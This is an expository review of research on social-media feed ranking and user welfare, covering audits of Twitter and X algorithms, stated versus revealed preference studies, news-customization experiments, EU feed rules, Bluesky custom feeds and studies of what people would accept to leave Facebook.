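If the company kept making the original feed harder to put down, Maya's visits would lengthen to 20 posts when p reached 0.91. At that point she would gain nothing from opening the app, and if p rose any further she would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no welfare. This could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

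Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful, because posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 when p is zero and rises by 0.04 with every increase of 0.1 in p. Maya's welfare would then rise from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, before falling to 9.2 at p = 0.8. Her sessions would lengthen throughout. Engagement can therefore keep rising after welfare has started to fall, and the session data would not show where the fall began.

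The model assumes that Maya knows how easily she gets carried away. One feed can therefore be worse for her than another, but never worse than no feed, because she would stay away from a feed that left her worse off. Real users may overestimate their self-control and could end up worse off by opening the app. Economists have tried to measure this overestimation separately. The model also doesn't specify what the reflective self wants to read, so researchers have to ask users.

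### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through the roughly 20 tweets in random order and said whether each one was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

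The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the chronological ones, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
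| Reader's feelings towards own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey, which were happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to make people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings to see whether users come back. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

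Overall, people barely preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, yet ranking has a large effect on how much they use the platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This contrast suggests that ranking makes the feed harder to stop reading without making it much better. It isn't conclusive, because the two measures are on different scales, and a slight improvement in every post might keep someone reading for much longer.

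People preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose, so the algorithm's small overall advantage most likely came from its choice of non-political tweets. This supports the idea that people value personalisation for entertainment and hobbies rather than politics.

It is less clear what people disliked about the political tweets. Those in the personalised feed were angrier, but they also came from the reader's opponents more often (16%, compared with 11% in the chronological feed). A low rating could mean that the reader was tired of insults or that she didn't want to hear from the other side.

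The participants came from a site for paid online tasks, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling can skip most of them. Considering every tweet helps to show what people want on reflection, but it may also make the effects on their emotions larger than in ordinary use.

### Ranking posts by what people say they want

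Milli and colleagues used the same answers to work out what a feed would contain if it followed users' stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those selected by Twitter's ranking, and they made people happier.

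However, the feed became less hostile almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many attacks on their opponents as before.

Suppose Maya's 20 tweets include eight about the tax. Three are insults aimed at its supporters, two are civil arguments against it, and three are insults aimed at opponents like her. She says yes to the first five and no to the last three. A feed that follows her answers will contain half as many insults, which looks like a large improvement in civility. But all the remaining insults will be aimed at Tom's side, and every tweet about the tax will agree with her, up from five in eight.

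These users still favoured their own side when they had time to think, which suggests that their demand for like-minded content is not only impulsive. If it were, it would be an internality, and a feed could correct the problem by asking users what they wanted. An objection to giving them such content therefore has to depend more on the harm it does to other people, or on readers not knowing how much accuracy they give up for it. Asking users whether they want a post solves neither problem.

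Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined a user's own group by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion partly by reflex and disapprove of this when asked, but see nothing wrong with favouring their own party.

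The Twitter result may overstate how much people want to avoid disagreement. Each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. None of the tweets Maya saw made a civil argument for the tax, so she could not say yes to one. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil arguments for the tax that she would welcome.

The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so this greatly reduced hostile content. It did not increase exposure to like-minded content, and the feed matched people's stated preferences just as well. A platform could therefore reduce hostility without going against users' stated preferences by favouring the less hostile of the posts they like equally.

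### The values people hold and the posts X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 what matters to them in life, rather than asking about individual posts. They used a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model scored how strongly the posts in each person's feed expressed each value, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

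They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of those values in posts from followed accounts, and with the ranking of the values that the algorithm promoted. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match, and −1 means that one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm favoured posts from those accounts that fitted their values less well. For example, it promoted posts about security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring for others.

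The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. This fits the finding by Gauthier and colleagues that X's ranking promoted conservative posts.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain part of the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Replies were only about 7% of the recorded actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, 7 replies would count for about twice as much as 93 likes. A Democrat who often argued with posts she disliked would therefore see more of them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had only 961 recorded actions, from 149 people, and did not test it experimentally.

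The negative correlation also does not mean that people's feeds were full of posts they objected to. Suppose that caring is Maya's most important value, and that 40% of the posts from accounts she follows express it. If the ranked feed cuts this to 35%, the algorithm has demoted caring, but many of the posts she sees still express it. People also don't want every post to express their deepest values. Someone who cares most about helping others may open X to read about football. The Twitter audit is therefore better evidence of what people want to see, while this study helps to explain how an algorithm can wrongly treat arguing with a post as a sign of wanting more like it.

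### Young adults as feed designers

Rating tweets one at a time may also miss preferences about the feed as a whole. Maya could reject each column that supports the tax and still sincerely say that she wants a balanced feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans under 25 to put together a whole feed.

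The participants first spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged with reliable sources more often in the mock feed. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy theory post had brought many more.

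The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with an unreliable source in the mock feed and then gave that kind of source at most one coin. By this standard, a person who comments on a false story to correct it has a gap too.

In the interviews, each participant arranged posts from a set of 15 into a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and had a similar mix of left and right. Their order resembled the engagement ranking even less than a random order did.

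Most participants said they wanted accuracy and a balance of views. One wanted to keep the fictional reader from assuming that their own side were always "the good guys". On this evidence, stated preferences don't lead to a one-sided feed, whereas the Twitter audit suggests they do.

The task probably explains much of the difference. The interviewees were choosing posts for a stranger and explaining their choices aloud to a researcher, so they may have picked a more balanced feed than they would choose for themselves. Nearly a third of them were also political independents, who have less reason to favour a side. The Twitter users were rating real posts for their own feeds, and there were 40 times as many of them, so their answers are a better guide to what users would tell a platform that asked them. The interviews show that many young people can describe a better feed, but they don't show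 whether those people would enjoy reading it.

Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Asking users to set their own priorities can't help much if they don't recognise the posts that meet them. Another two participants deliberately imitated a company trying to keep people on its site.

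### How attitudes depend on the type of content

People's attitudes to personalisation depend on what the algorithm is selecting. For *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how comfortable they were with websites and apps that selected content for them automatically. They were most comfortable with this for weather, and majorities were comfortable with it for music and online television. Close to half were comfortable with it for news, and the share was lowest for social media and video feeds. On social media, 54% of under-35s were comfortable with automatic selection, compared with 38% of older people.

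This order roughly follows how well users can judge the result. Listeners know within a minute whether they like a song, but readers can't easily tell which important stories their feed left out. Some people uncomfortable with personalised news worried about missing such stories. Others thought the algorithm was bad at guessing their interests, objected to the surveillance, or wanted to make up their own minds. Those who were comfortable mostly valued relevance and saving time, and a few thought an algorithm was less biased than a human editor.

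However, someone may feel uneasy about TikTok's algorithm and still get more from it than from a weather app she trusts completely. The answers are therefore better evidence that people see risks in personalised news than that it makes them worse off.

Surveys also suggest that people who want like-minded news produce more data about their news habits than everyone else. According to the Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, 22% of respondents in 2026 preferred news that shares their view, about half as many as preferred impartial news, and 15% preferred news that challenges it. Those who prefer like-minded news are more likely to share and comment on news, to read it many times a day and to pay for it.

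Suppose that in a group of 100 people, the 22 who want like-minded news each share five articles a week and the other 78 share one each. The 22 supply 110 of the 188 shares, or 59%. A platform that counted shares would conclude that most demand was for like-minded news, although only 22% of its users wanted it. A personalised feed partly avoids this error by predicting each user's response separately. But it still uses what a user's friends have shared and what is popular, so the most active minority can affect what everyone else sees.

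In seven of the 48 markets, the most common choice was news that shared the respondent's view rather than impartial news. Across the 40 markets with data for both years, the share who wanted like-minded news fell by four percentage points between 2020 and 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean people became more open-minded, because the share who answered "don't know" rose by five points.

### Whether the answers are honest

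One objection to all this evidence is that people give answers that sound good, and wanting balanced news sounds better than wanting news that disparages one's opponents. The Reuters Institute found that people's own preference for impartial news closely matched what they thought others should read. Many respondents evidently regard impartiality as a norm, and some may have reported that norm instead of their own taste.

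Respondents' wish to look good could explain why Twitter users turned down angry political tweets and why young people filled a stranger's feed with fact-checks, but it doesn't easily explain why the Twitter users' answers favoured their own side. Anyone trying to appear fair-minded would have said yes to more tweets from opponents, which would have made the preference for like-minded content look smaller than it was. That preference is therefore one of the more credible results from these surveys.

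Another test of survey answers is whether they predict what people later do. Platforms have a commercial reason to check this, and many already use surveys in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys this way. These platforms put a question under a small random sample of posts, which helps to keep the most active users from dominating the results as they dominate likes and shares. They then train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as Meta does with its "worth your time" question.

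Predictions of users' survey answers can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). Few people answer surveys, and a model that works for posts about cats may fail for posts about politics. Engagement is much easier to predict because platforms have much more data on it.

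In January 2026, Meta described a system of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Viewers rated only 48.3% of the videos picked by the company's older rules for guessing interests as good matches, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also identified 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered good matches, up from 45.4%.

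Meta then tested the model in an experiment with more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Showing people what they say they want therefore need not reduce use, at least when the survey is about interests. But the survey doesn't measure whether people were glad to have spent the time, and a video can match someone's interests even when she would rather be asleep.

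### Predicting whether users will return

Companies care about surveys largely because short-term engagement can be a poor guide to whether users stay. Facebook once removed some measures of quality, such as a penalty for clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising.

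In the model of impulsive and reflective choice, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning to it is better evidence of what people want than staying on it. But returning shows only that they expect to gain something, not how much. Maya would return to a feed that gave her a welfare of 6 just as she would to one that gave her 12.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tested which survey answers predict whether users return. They compared three questions that users in 18 countries answered after watching a video: how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, whether it matched their interests, and whether it was worth their time. Each question had between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers.

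Using records of behaviour alone, the researchers' predictions of whether a person would return the next day were correct 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83%, but answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. During the 14 days when the company used predicted intentions to return in its ranking, reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%, while the number of sessions per user rose by only 0.03%.

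This is good evidence that survey answers are more than flattery, since one of them predicted behaviour better than a detailed click history alone. But it supports people's forecasts of what they will do, not their judgement of what is good for them. For example, a person who can't stop watching may correctly predict that she will be back tomorrow.

Bakhshi and colleagues found that people who intended to return also tended to say that videos were worth their time, but this answer did not help predict whether they actually came back. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted return would therefore drop the question about time well spent, which comes closest to asking whether users are better off.

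## What people pick when asked to choose deliberately

Some researchers have asked people to pause, shown them their options and let them make a choice that takes effect. They did this to try to avoid the weaknesses of surveys, whose answers don't commit people to anything, and of clicks, which take almost no thought.

### A menu of news pages

For the experiment in *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri and colleagues recruited American Facebook users through advertisements that did not say what the study was about. All participants let the researchers see which news pages they followed. In early 2025, 3,353 people completed a first survey, and 2,182 of them returned about a week later for the experiment.

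In the first survey, participants learned two scales. Slant ran from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and was based on the politics of the Facebook users who share an outlet's articles. Reliability ran from 0 to 100 and came from NewsGuard, a company that rates outlets on nine standards such as correcting errors and avoiding deceptive headlines. Participants then marked on a grid their ideal average slant and reliability for their pages.

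Their actual pages were typically more partisan and less reliable than this ideal. The average gap was 0.39 on the slant scale, roughly the distance between MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and 15 points on the reliability scale. People had a fairly good idea of how slanted their pages were (the correlation between believed and actual slant was 0.61) but a poor idea of how reliable they were (0.19). Mistaken beliefs about their pages could therefore explain much of the gap in reliability, but probably not the gap in slant.

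Another explanation is that people had never really chosen their pages. Only 28% said they typically followed a news page because they had looked for it. Most did so after seeing someone share a post, and the rest because Facebook suggested the page. When asked, 70% could not remember the last news page they had followed, and only 8% of those who said they could remember named it correctly.

The models of taste and trust assume that readers choose more carefully than this. Braghieri and colleagues compare a deliberate user with a passive one who has the same preferences. For both, following a page is worth

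u = αr − γ|s − p|,

where r is how reliable the user thinks the page is, p is the page's slant and s is the user's own political position. The weights α and γ measure how much the user cares about reliability and agreement. A deliberate user considers every page and makes changes whenever new information alters r. A passive user keeps the same pages until something prompts a review, and then considers only the pages in view.

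Suppose Maya's position is 0.3, α is 0.01 and γ is 1. Years ago she followed a page with a slant of 0.8 and a reliability of 70. That page is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 to her, while a page with a slant of 0.4 and a reliability of 85 would be worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. If she is passive, she may never follow the better page, even after reading that it is reliable, but she will if someone shows her a button to follow it.

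### Separating the menu from the information

To find out which kind of user is more common, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups. Three groups saw a menu of 12 outlets they did not follow, drawn from across the political range, and up to 12 they already followed. One click on the menu changed the person's real Facebook account. The first of these groups saw only the menu, the second also saw the outlets' slant, and the third saw their reliability scores. A fourth group received the reliability scores without the menu, and a control group received nothing.

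The table shows the changes immediately afterwards, compared with the control group, which had an average slant of 0.45 (ignoring direction) and an average reliability of 86.5. Distance from the ideal is in standard deviations.

| Group | Slant | Reliability | Distance from stated ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu only | −0.058 | +0.5 | −0.12 |
| Menu and slant scores | −0.052 | +0.1 | −0.12 |
| Menu and reliability scores | −0.073 | +2.5 | −0.12 |
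| Reliability scores only | −0.001 | −0.1 | 0.00 |

With the menu alone, 71% of people followed or unfollowed at least one page. By the end of the experiment they had added 1.9 pages on average, while people who received only the scores had added 0.09. Deliberate users would have ignored the menu and acted on the scores. But the scores were useful, since reliability rose significantly only in the group that had both the scores and the menu.

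The sample was 73% female, 94% white and mostly Democratic. When the researchers weighted it to resemble the American population, the scores alone did reduce slant slightly, by 0.02 after four weeks, but still much less than the menu did.

Slant fell because people added outlets from the other side. Among people whose pages had leaned one way, the menus raised the share of opposing pages from about 2% to 8%. The individual pages were no more moderate. For example, if Maya follows two pages with a slant of 0.6 and adds one at −0.6, her average drops to 0.2, even though all three pages are equally partisan. If she had said her ideal was 0.2 because she wanted calm, centrist reporting, the researchers would count her as having reached it, but she still would not have the news she wanted.

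### How close people came to their ideal

The last column of the table combines the gaps in slant and reliability into a single distance. The researchers convert each gap to standard deviations and calculate √(a² + b²), where a is the slant gap and b is the reliability gap. Someone with a slant gap of 0.8 and a reliability gap of 0.6 is at a distance of 1.0. If the slant gap shrinks to 0.5, the distance falls to 0.78.

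People chose fairly well from the menu. The menu-only group moved 56% as far towards their ideal slant as they could have with the number of pages each person changed. But they changed too few pages to get very close to it. Slant fell by about 0.06, which is small compared with the average gap of 0.39.

The changes lasted, and after four weeks the effect of the menu alone on slant was −0.049, nearly as large as at first. Because people might have kept unwanted pages out of inertia, the researchers showed everyone in the menu groups the menu again to make it easy to undo earlier choices. People had dropped only 5% of the pages they had added. They also trusted the news on Facebook slightly more than the control group did, and may have been slightly more satisfied with it (p = 0.064). Among participants who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page more than doubled the chance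 of visiting the outlet's website in the next month.

It is harder to say how much better off the menu made people. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that following a page takes about three seconds, which is worth 2.5 cents at the $30 an hour they paid participants. They argue that such a small cost can't explain why people hadn't already changed their pages. Passivity is a good explanation, but people might also care little about which news pages they follow. If so, their old pages were a poor guide to their preferences, but changing those pages did them little good.

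The menu itself also strongly influenced what people chose. In the four weeks after seeing it, only 6.3% of the menu-only group added an outlet that was not on it. The researchers had left out low-reliability outlets to avoid spreading misinformation, so the experiment can't show how many people would deliberately have chosen one. Simulations ruled out random clicking, but people would probably have chosen different pages from a different menu.

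### Choosing without an audience

Participants might have added respectable pages to please the researchers, particularly after seeing reliability scores. Braghieri and colleagues tested this with a sixth group of 310 people. The researchers gave up access to this group's Facebook data before showing them the menu and the reliability scores, and told them that nobody would see which pages they followed from then on. Four weeks later the researchers unexpectedly asked for access again, and 99% of those who took the final survey agreed.

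Among people who thought nobody was watching, reliability rose by 1.8 points and slant fell by 0.078. In the group that knew the researchers were watching, reliability rose by 2.3 points and slant fell by 0.069. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant. A wish to please the researchers may have added a little to the effect on reliability, but it can't explain most of it. People may have exaggerated how much they value reliable news in the first survey, but their move towards it when they thought nobody was watching makes their stated ideals more credible.

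### One story in several versions

Choosing an outlet means choosing its subjects, tone and politics together. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, separated these by building a phone app that kept the stories the same but let readers change how they were written. The app took articles from the Associated Press, an American news agency, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to write a neutral summary ("Regular") and several alternatives. Readers could move a slider to make every article more entertaining, more positive, more negative or less complex. Some readers could also choose a liberal or conservative version, and others a version called "Facts Only".

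The liberal and conservative versions differed in wording and emphasis. In a story about Republican lawmakers' worries over Donald Trump's government cuts, the conservative version called the worries "thoughtful" and the reforms "ambitious", while the liberal headline mentioned criticism for "overreach". In an automated check, the alternative versions kept about 96% of the main facts in the neutral summary.

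Chopra and colleagues first tested whether people wanted such choices. They described the app to 5,005 Americans, mentioning the sliders to some and not to others. Mentioning the sliders raised the share who downloaded the app from 6.8% to 9.6%, an increase of about 40%. The share was almost the same whether the sliders offered political versions (9.4%) or a facts-only version (9.7%). More than 90% of each group didn't download the app, and those who did used it for only about two minutes on the first day.

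Studying reading habits required more users, so the main experiment paid people to read. For ten days, its 3,478 participants received $1 for each day they opened at least three articles. They could then use the app unpaid for another ten days. Participants learned about the sliders only after downloading the app, so the sliders did not affect who joined. A control group had no sliders and received every article in one randomly chosen version, without being told which.

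The table shows how people with sliders divided their reading time during the paid period.

| Version | Offered political versions | Offered Facts Only |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 37% | 18% |
| Facts Only | not offered | 46% |
| Liberal | 17% | not offered |
| Conservative | 8% | not offered |
| Entertaining, less complex, more positive or more negative | 38% | 36% |

Democrats spent 24% of their time in the liberal version and Republicans 25% in the conservative one. Very few used the sliders to see how the other side would tell a story. Non-voters spent 8% of their time in either political version, compared with 27% for voters, and preferred entertaining or simple articles.

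Chopra and colleagues conclude that most people want neutral reporting but a substantial minority want it slanted. The minority's choices are good evidence of a preference for news that agrees with the reader, because people had time to think, the versions had clear labels, and the researchers had told them that the main facts would be the same in each. Some may still have thought that their own side's wording described those facts more accurately.

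### What the facts-only choice proves

The researchers offered no reader both Facts Only and a political version. In the first group, a reader who likes the conservative version best, Facts Only second and Regular third would read the conservative version and count towards the demand for slant. In the second group, the same reader would read Facts Only and count towards the demand for neutrality. If the researchers had also offered Facts Only to the first group, it might have drawn away nearly all of the 25% of time spent on political versions, or hardly any.

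The two groups are also not fully comparable. The original registration, *AI Customization and the Market for News* (Chopra, 2024), specified a sample of 2,500 people and listed no control group with facts-only articles. The researchers recruited too few people in autumn 2024 and ran a second wave in early 2025, when they added the facts-only version. Everyone with that version therefore used the app in early 2025, while some people with political versions had used it around the presidential election.

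The label may partly explain why people chose Facts Only. The app told readers that it "makes the article less opinionated", and few people would want to think of themselves as preferring opinions to facts. The rewritten articles were not very distinctive. When Chopra and colleagues showed other people a rewritten article beside the regular one, about 70% correctly picked the facts-only version. Guessing alone would give 50%, so if everyone who couldn't tell the difference guessed, only about 40% could tell (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7).

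The control group saw no labels, so its reading time is a better test of the articles themselves. In the unpaid period, this group spent 21% of its reading time on facts-only articles, after adjusting for the number of people assigned to each version. An equal split between the six versions would have been 17%. Readers who could choose the labelled version spent about half of their time on it. Some of this difference must come from being able to choose, since control readers could only read more or less of what they were given, but the label could also have contributed.

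### More satisfaction without more use

Readers with sliders were more satisfied with their news than the control group, by 0.19 standard deviations if they were offered Facts Only and by 0.09 if they were offered political versions. But they spent no more time on the app than the control group during the unpaid period.

The clearest case is negative news. People with sliders spent only 1% or 2% of their time in the more negative version. But control readers who were given that version used the app about as much as those given the regular one, even though they were less satisfied. This supports the idea that people will read negative articles they would not have chosen on reflection.

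However, the size of the gain depends heavily on who the slider users are compared with. The control group included Democrats given conservative articles and people given very cheerful ones. Control readers who happened to receive the regular, facts-only or less complex version were about as satisfied as people with sliders. Much of the benefit of choosing therefore seems to have come from avoiding versions that few people would want, and an ordinary news agency report might have served most readers nearly as well.

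The sliders had no detectable effect on political polarisation or on scores in a news quiz. This is weak evidence about personalised feeds, because the app changed the wording of stories for about three weeks, whereas a feed also determines which stories people see.

The participants were not typical readers either. About a fifth of the people who completed the recruitment survey took part, and those who trusted AI were more likely to join. Of the participants, 88% had at least some college education. The experiment on Facebook pages also excluded everyone who followed no news pages. Both groups had some interest in news, so they may have clearer views about how they want it than people who use Facebook for other reasons.

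### Adding a source and replacing a story

On Facebook, people used their choices to add outlets from the other side, but in the app, hardly anyone read the other side's version of a story. One reason may be that following an opposing page only adds a few posts to a feed, which the reader can scroll past, while reading the conservative version of a story means not reading the neutral one. A Democrat could reasonably want to know what conservative newspapers are reporting without wanting a conservative account of everything.

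People's demand for like-minded content depends on whether they are choosing single posts or outlets. In the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by users' ratings of each one showed them fewer posts from the other political side. Letting users choose from a menu of outlets might show them more.

### Paying for a better algorithm

Choosing an algorithm may be harder than choosing an outlet or a version of an article, because users see only the algorithm's results. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people can recognise an algorithm that serves them well. The study used lotteries instead of posts, which let a researcher work out how much each option is worth to each person.

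The 284 participants first stated the smallest sure amount they would accept instead of an even chance of winning $10, which showed how much they disliked risk. They then chose from lists of ten lotteries, each with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm put the lotteries that suited the participant best at the top. The other, biased algorithm also considered what each lottery would cost the platform. A cautious person might like a certain $5 as much as a gamble that pays $6 on average, and the biased algorithm would rank the certain $5 higher because it would cost the platform less.

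Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They chose the top lottery 45% of the time with the aligned algorithm and 21% of the time with the biased one, so they noticed that the lists differed. They still did worse with the biased algorithm, which reduced the value of the chosen lottery by about $0.57 a round for a person indifferent to risk.

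Schleef then gave participants $1 and a slider that set the chance of having each algorithm for the last ten rounds. An even chance was free, and each percentage point away from it cost two cents, so the whole dollar would raise the chance of the better algorithm from 50% to 100%. Since only one round counted for payment, spending the dollar was financially worthwhile only if the better algorithm was worth over $2 more per round than the other. The difference was smaller than that for every participant, so nobody could expect to gain money by moving the slider.

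On average, participants paid $0.14 for the aligned algorithm. That bought an extra seven percentage points, worth about four cents to someone indifferent to risk (0.07 × $0.57). They took about 18 seconds a round with either algorithm, so they were probably not paying to save effort. How much each person had gained from the better algorithm, the time saved, the person's attitude to risk and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in payments.

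Random payments would have averaged about zero, because people could pay for either algorithm. The positive average suggests that participants had some sense of which algorithm was better, though not of how much better. The weak relationship may be partly due to the design, since 20 rounds gave people little experience with the algorithms and the differences at stake were small. Users of a real feed have far more experience with it, but they aren't shown the possible payoffs of each post or their probabilities. Schleef reasonably concludes that giving consumers a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

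### Controls on existing platforms

EU law already requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer a feed that isn't personalised, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a guide to the law of that name. This feed may show posts in chronological order or follow some other rule. Users can therefore reject profiling, but the law doesn't require platforms to offer a personalised feed with different aims, such as one that favours reliable outlets.

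The controls vary in how easy they are to use. *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish public fund Sitra, gives LinkedIn five out of five because users can switch to the newest posts temporarily or permanently. On TikTok, users have to find "Content preferences" in the settings and turn off "Personalised feeds".

Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, published a complaint to the Irish regulator that accused Meta of breaking the EU's rules on non-profiled feeds. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom also took Meta to court before the Netherlands' elections of October 2025. According to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the group argued that Facebook and Instagram made the non-profiled feed hard to find and brought back the profiled one at the start of every session. The court found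 that Meta had broken the rules on user control and on non-profiled recommendations.

There seem to be no published figures on how many Europeans use these options. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because people may prefer personalised feeds, not know about the setting, or have given up trying to change it. The menu experiment suggests that many people leave things as they are even when a change would take seconds and bring them closer to what they say they want.

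### Choosing a feed on Bluesky

Bluesky offers much more choice. Since May 2023, anyone has been able to build a feed for others to use, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) describes how users can subscribe to several feeds and switch between them. Many feeds are about a subject rather than a political view. One popular feed carries posts chosen by scientists, and another collects posts that mention palaeontology.

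Early use of Bluesky's feeds was limited. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, counted almost 40,000 feeds by spring 2024, but only 139,000 of 5 million users (just under 3%) had "liked" one. More people may have used them, because Bluesky keeps saved feeds private.

The number of feeds has since more than doubled. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) collected 88,302 feeds, of which 49,069 had at least one subscriber. Half of those had three subscribers or fewer, while the largest had 50,757. The study reports 1.32 million "unique subscribers", but this equals 49,069 feeds multiplied by their average of 26.9 subscribers, so it probably counts people once for each feed they subscribe to. The actual number of people is likely to be lower.

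Defaults may explain much of this pattern. Bluesky's default in 2024 was a chronological feed, and few users had publicly endorsed an alternative. X's default was a ranked feed, and most participants in the 2023 trial had been using that feed. The two platforms attract different people, so the comparison is rough. But if most people keep whichever feed they are given, a default's popularity is weak evidence that they prefer it.

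Platforms could learn more by occasionally asking users to choose. Braghieri and colleagues suggest prompts like the existing reminders to check privacy settings. In the experiments, people given only experience of two algorithms could barely tell what the better one was worth, so a prompt would probably work best if it described the options in terms users can judge, such as which outlets they would see.

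## What people would pay or accept for social media and news

Someone's choice between two feeds shows which she prefers, but not by how much. Researchers can measure how much people value something by offering them money to give it up. Most of the amounts below are for whole platforms, since people can picture a month without Facebook more easily than a month with its posts ranked differently.

### Making honest answers pay

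If a researcher simply asks Maya how much she would want for leaving Facebook for four weeks, she has a reason to exaggerate. Researchers usually address this by letting her answer determine whether she leaves, but not how much she receives. She names the smallest payment she would accept, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she leaves and receives the offer. Otherwise she stays and gets nothing.

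Suppose she values four weeks of Facebook at $80, and every offer from $0 to $200 is equally likely. If she says $120 and the offer is $100, she misses a gain of $20. If she says $50 and the offer is $60, she has to leave Facebook for $20 less than it is worth to her. On average she gains $36 by naming $80, compared with $32 by naming $120 and about $34 by naming $50. She does best by naming her true value, but a careless answer costs her only a few dollars on average, so individual valuations tend to be rough.

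### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Roughly 60% would accept $102 or less, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these users to deactivate.

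Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarised, but their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly.

People had therefore demanded a substantial payment to give up Facebook, even though it made them feel slightly worse on average. They may have misjudged its effect on them. They may also have wanted things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as news of a cousin's baby or a place in the parents' group at school.

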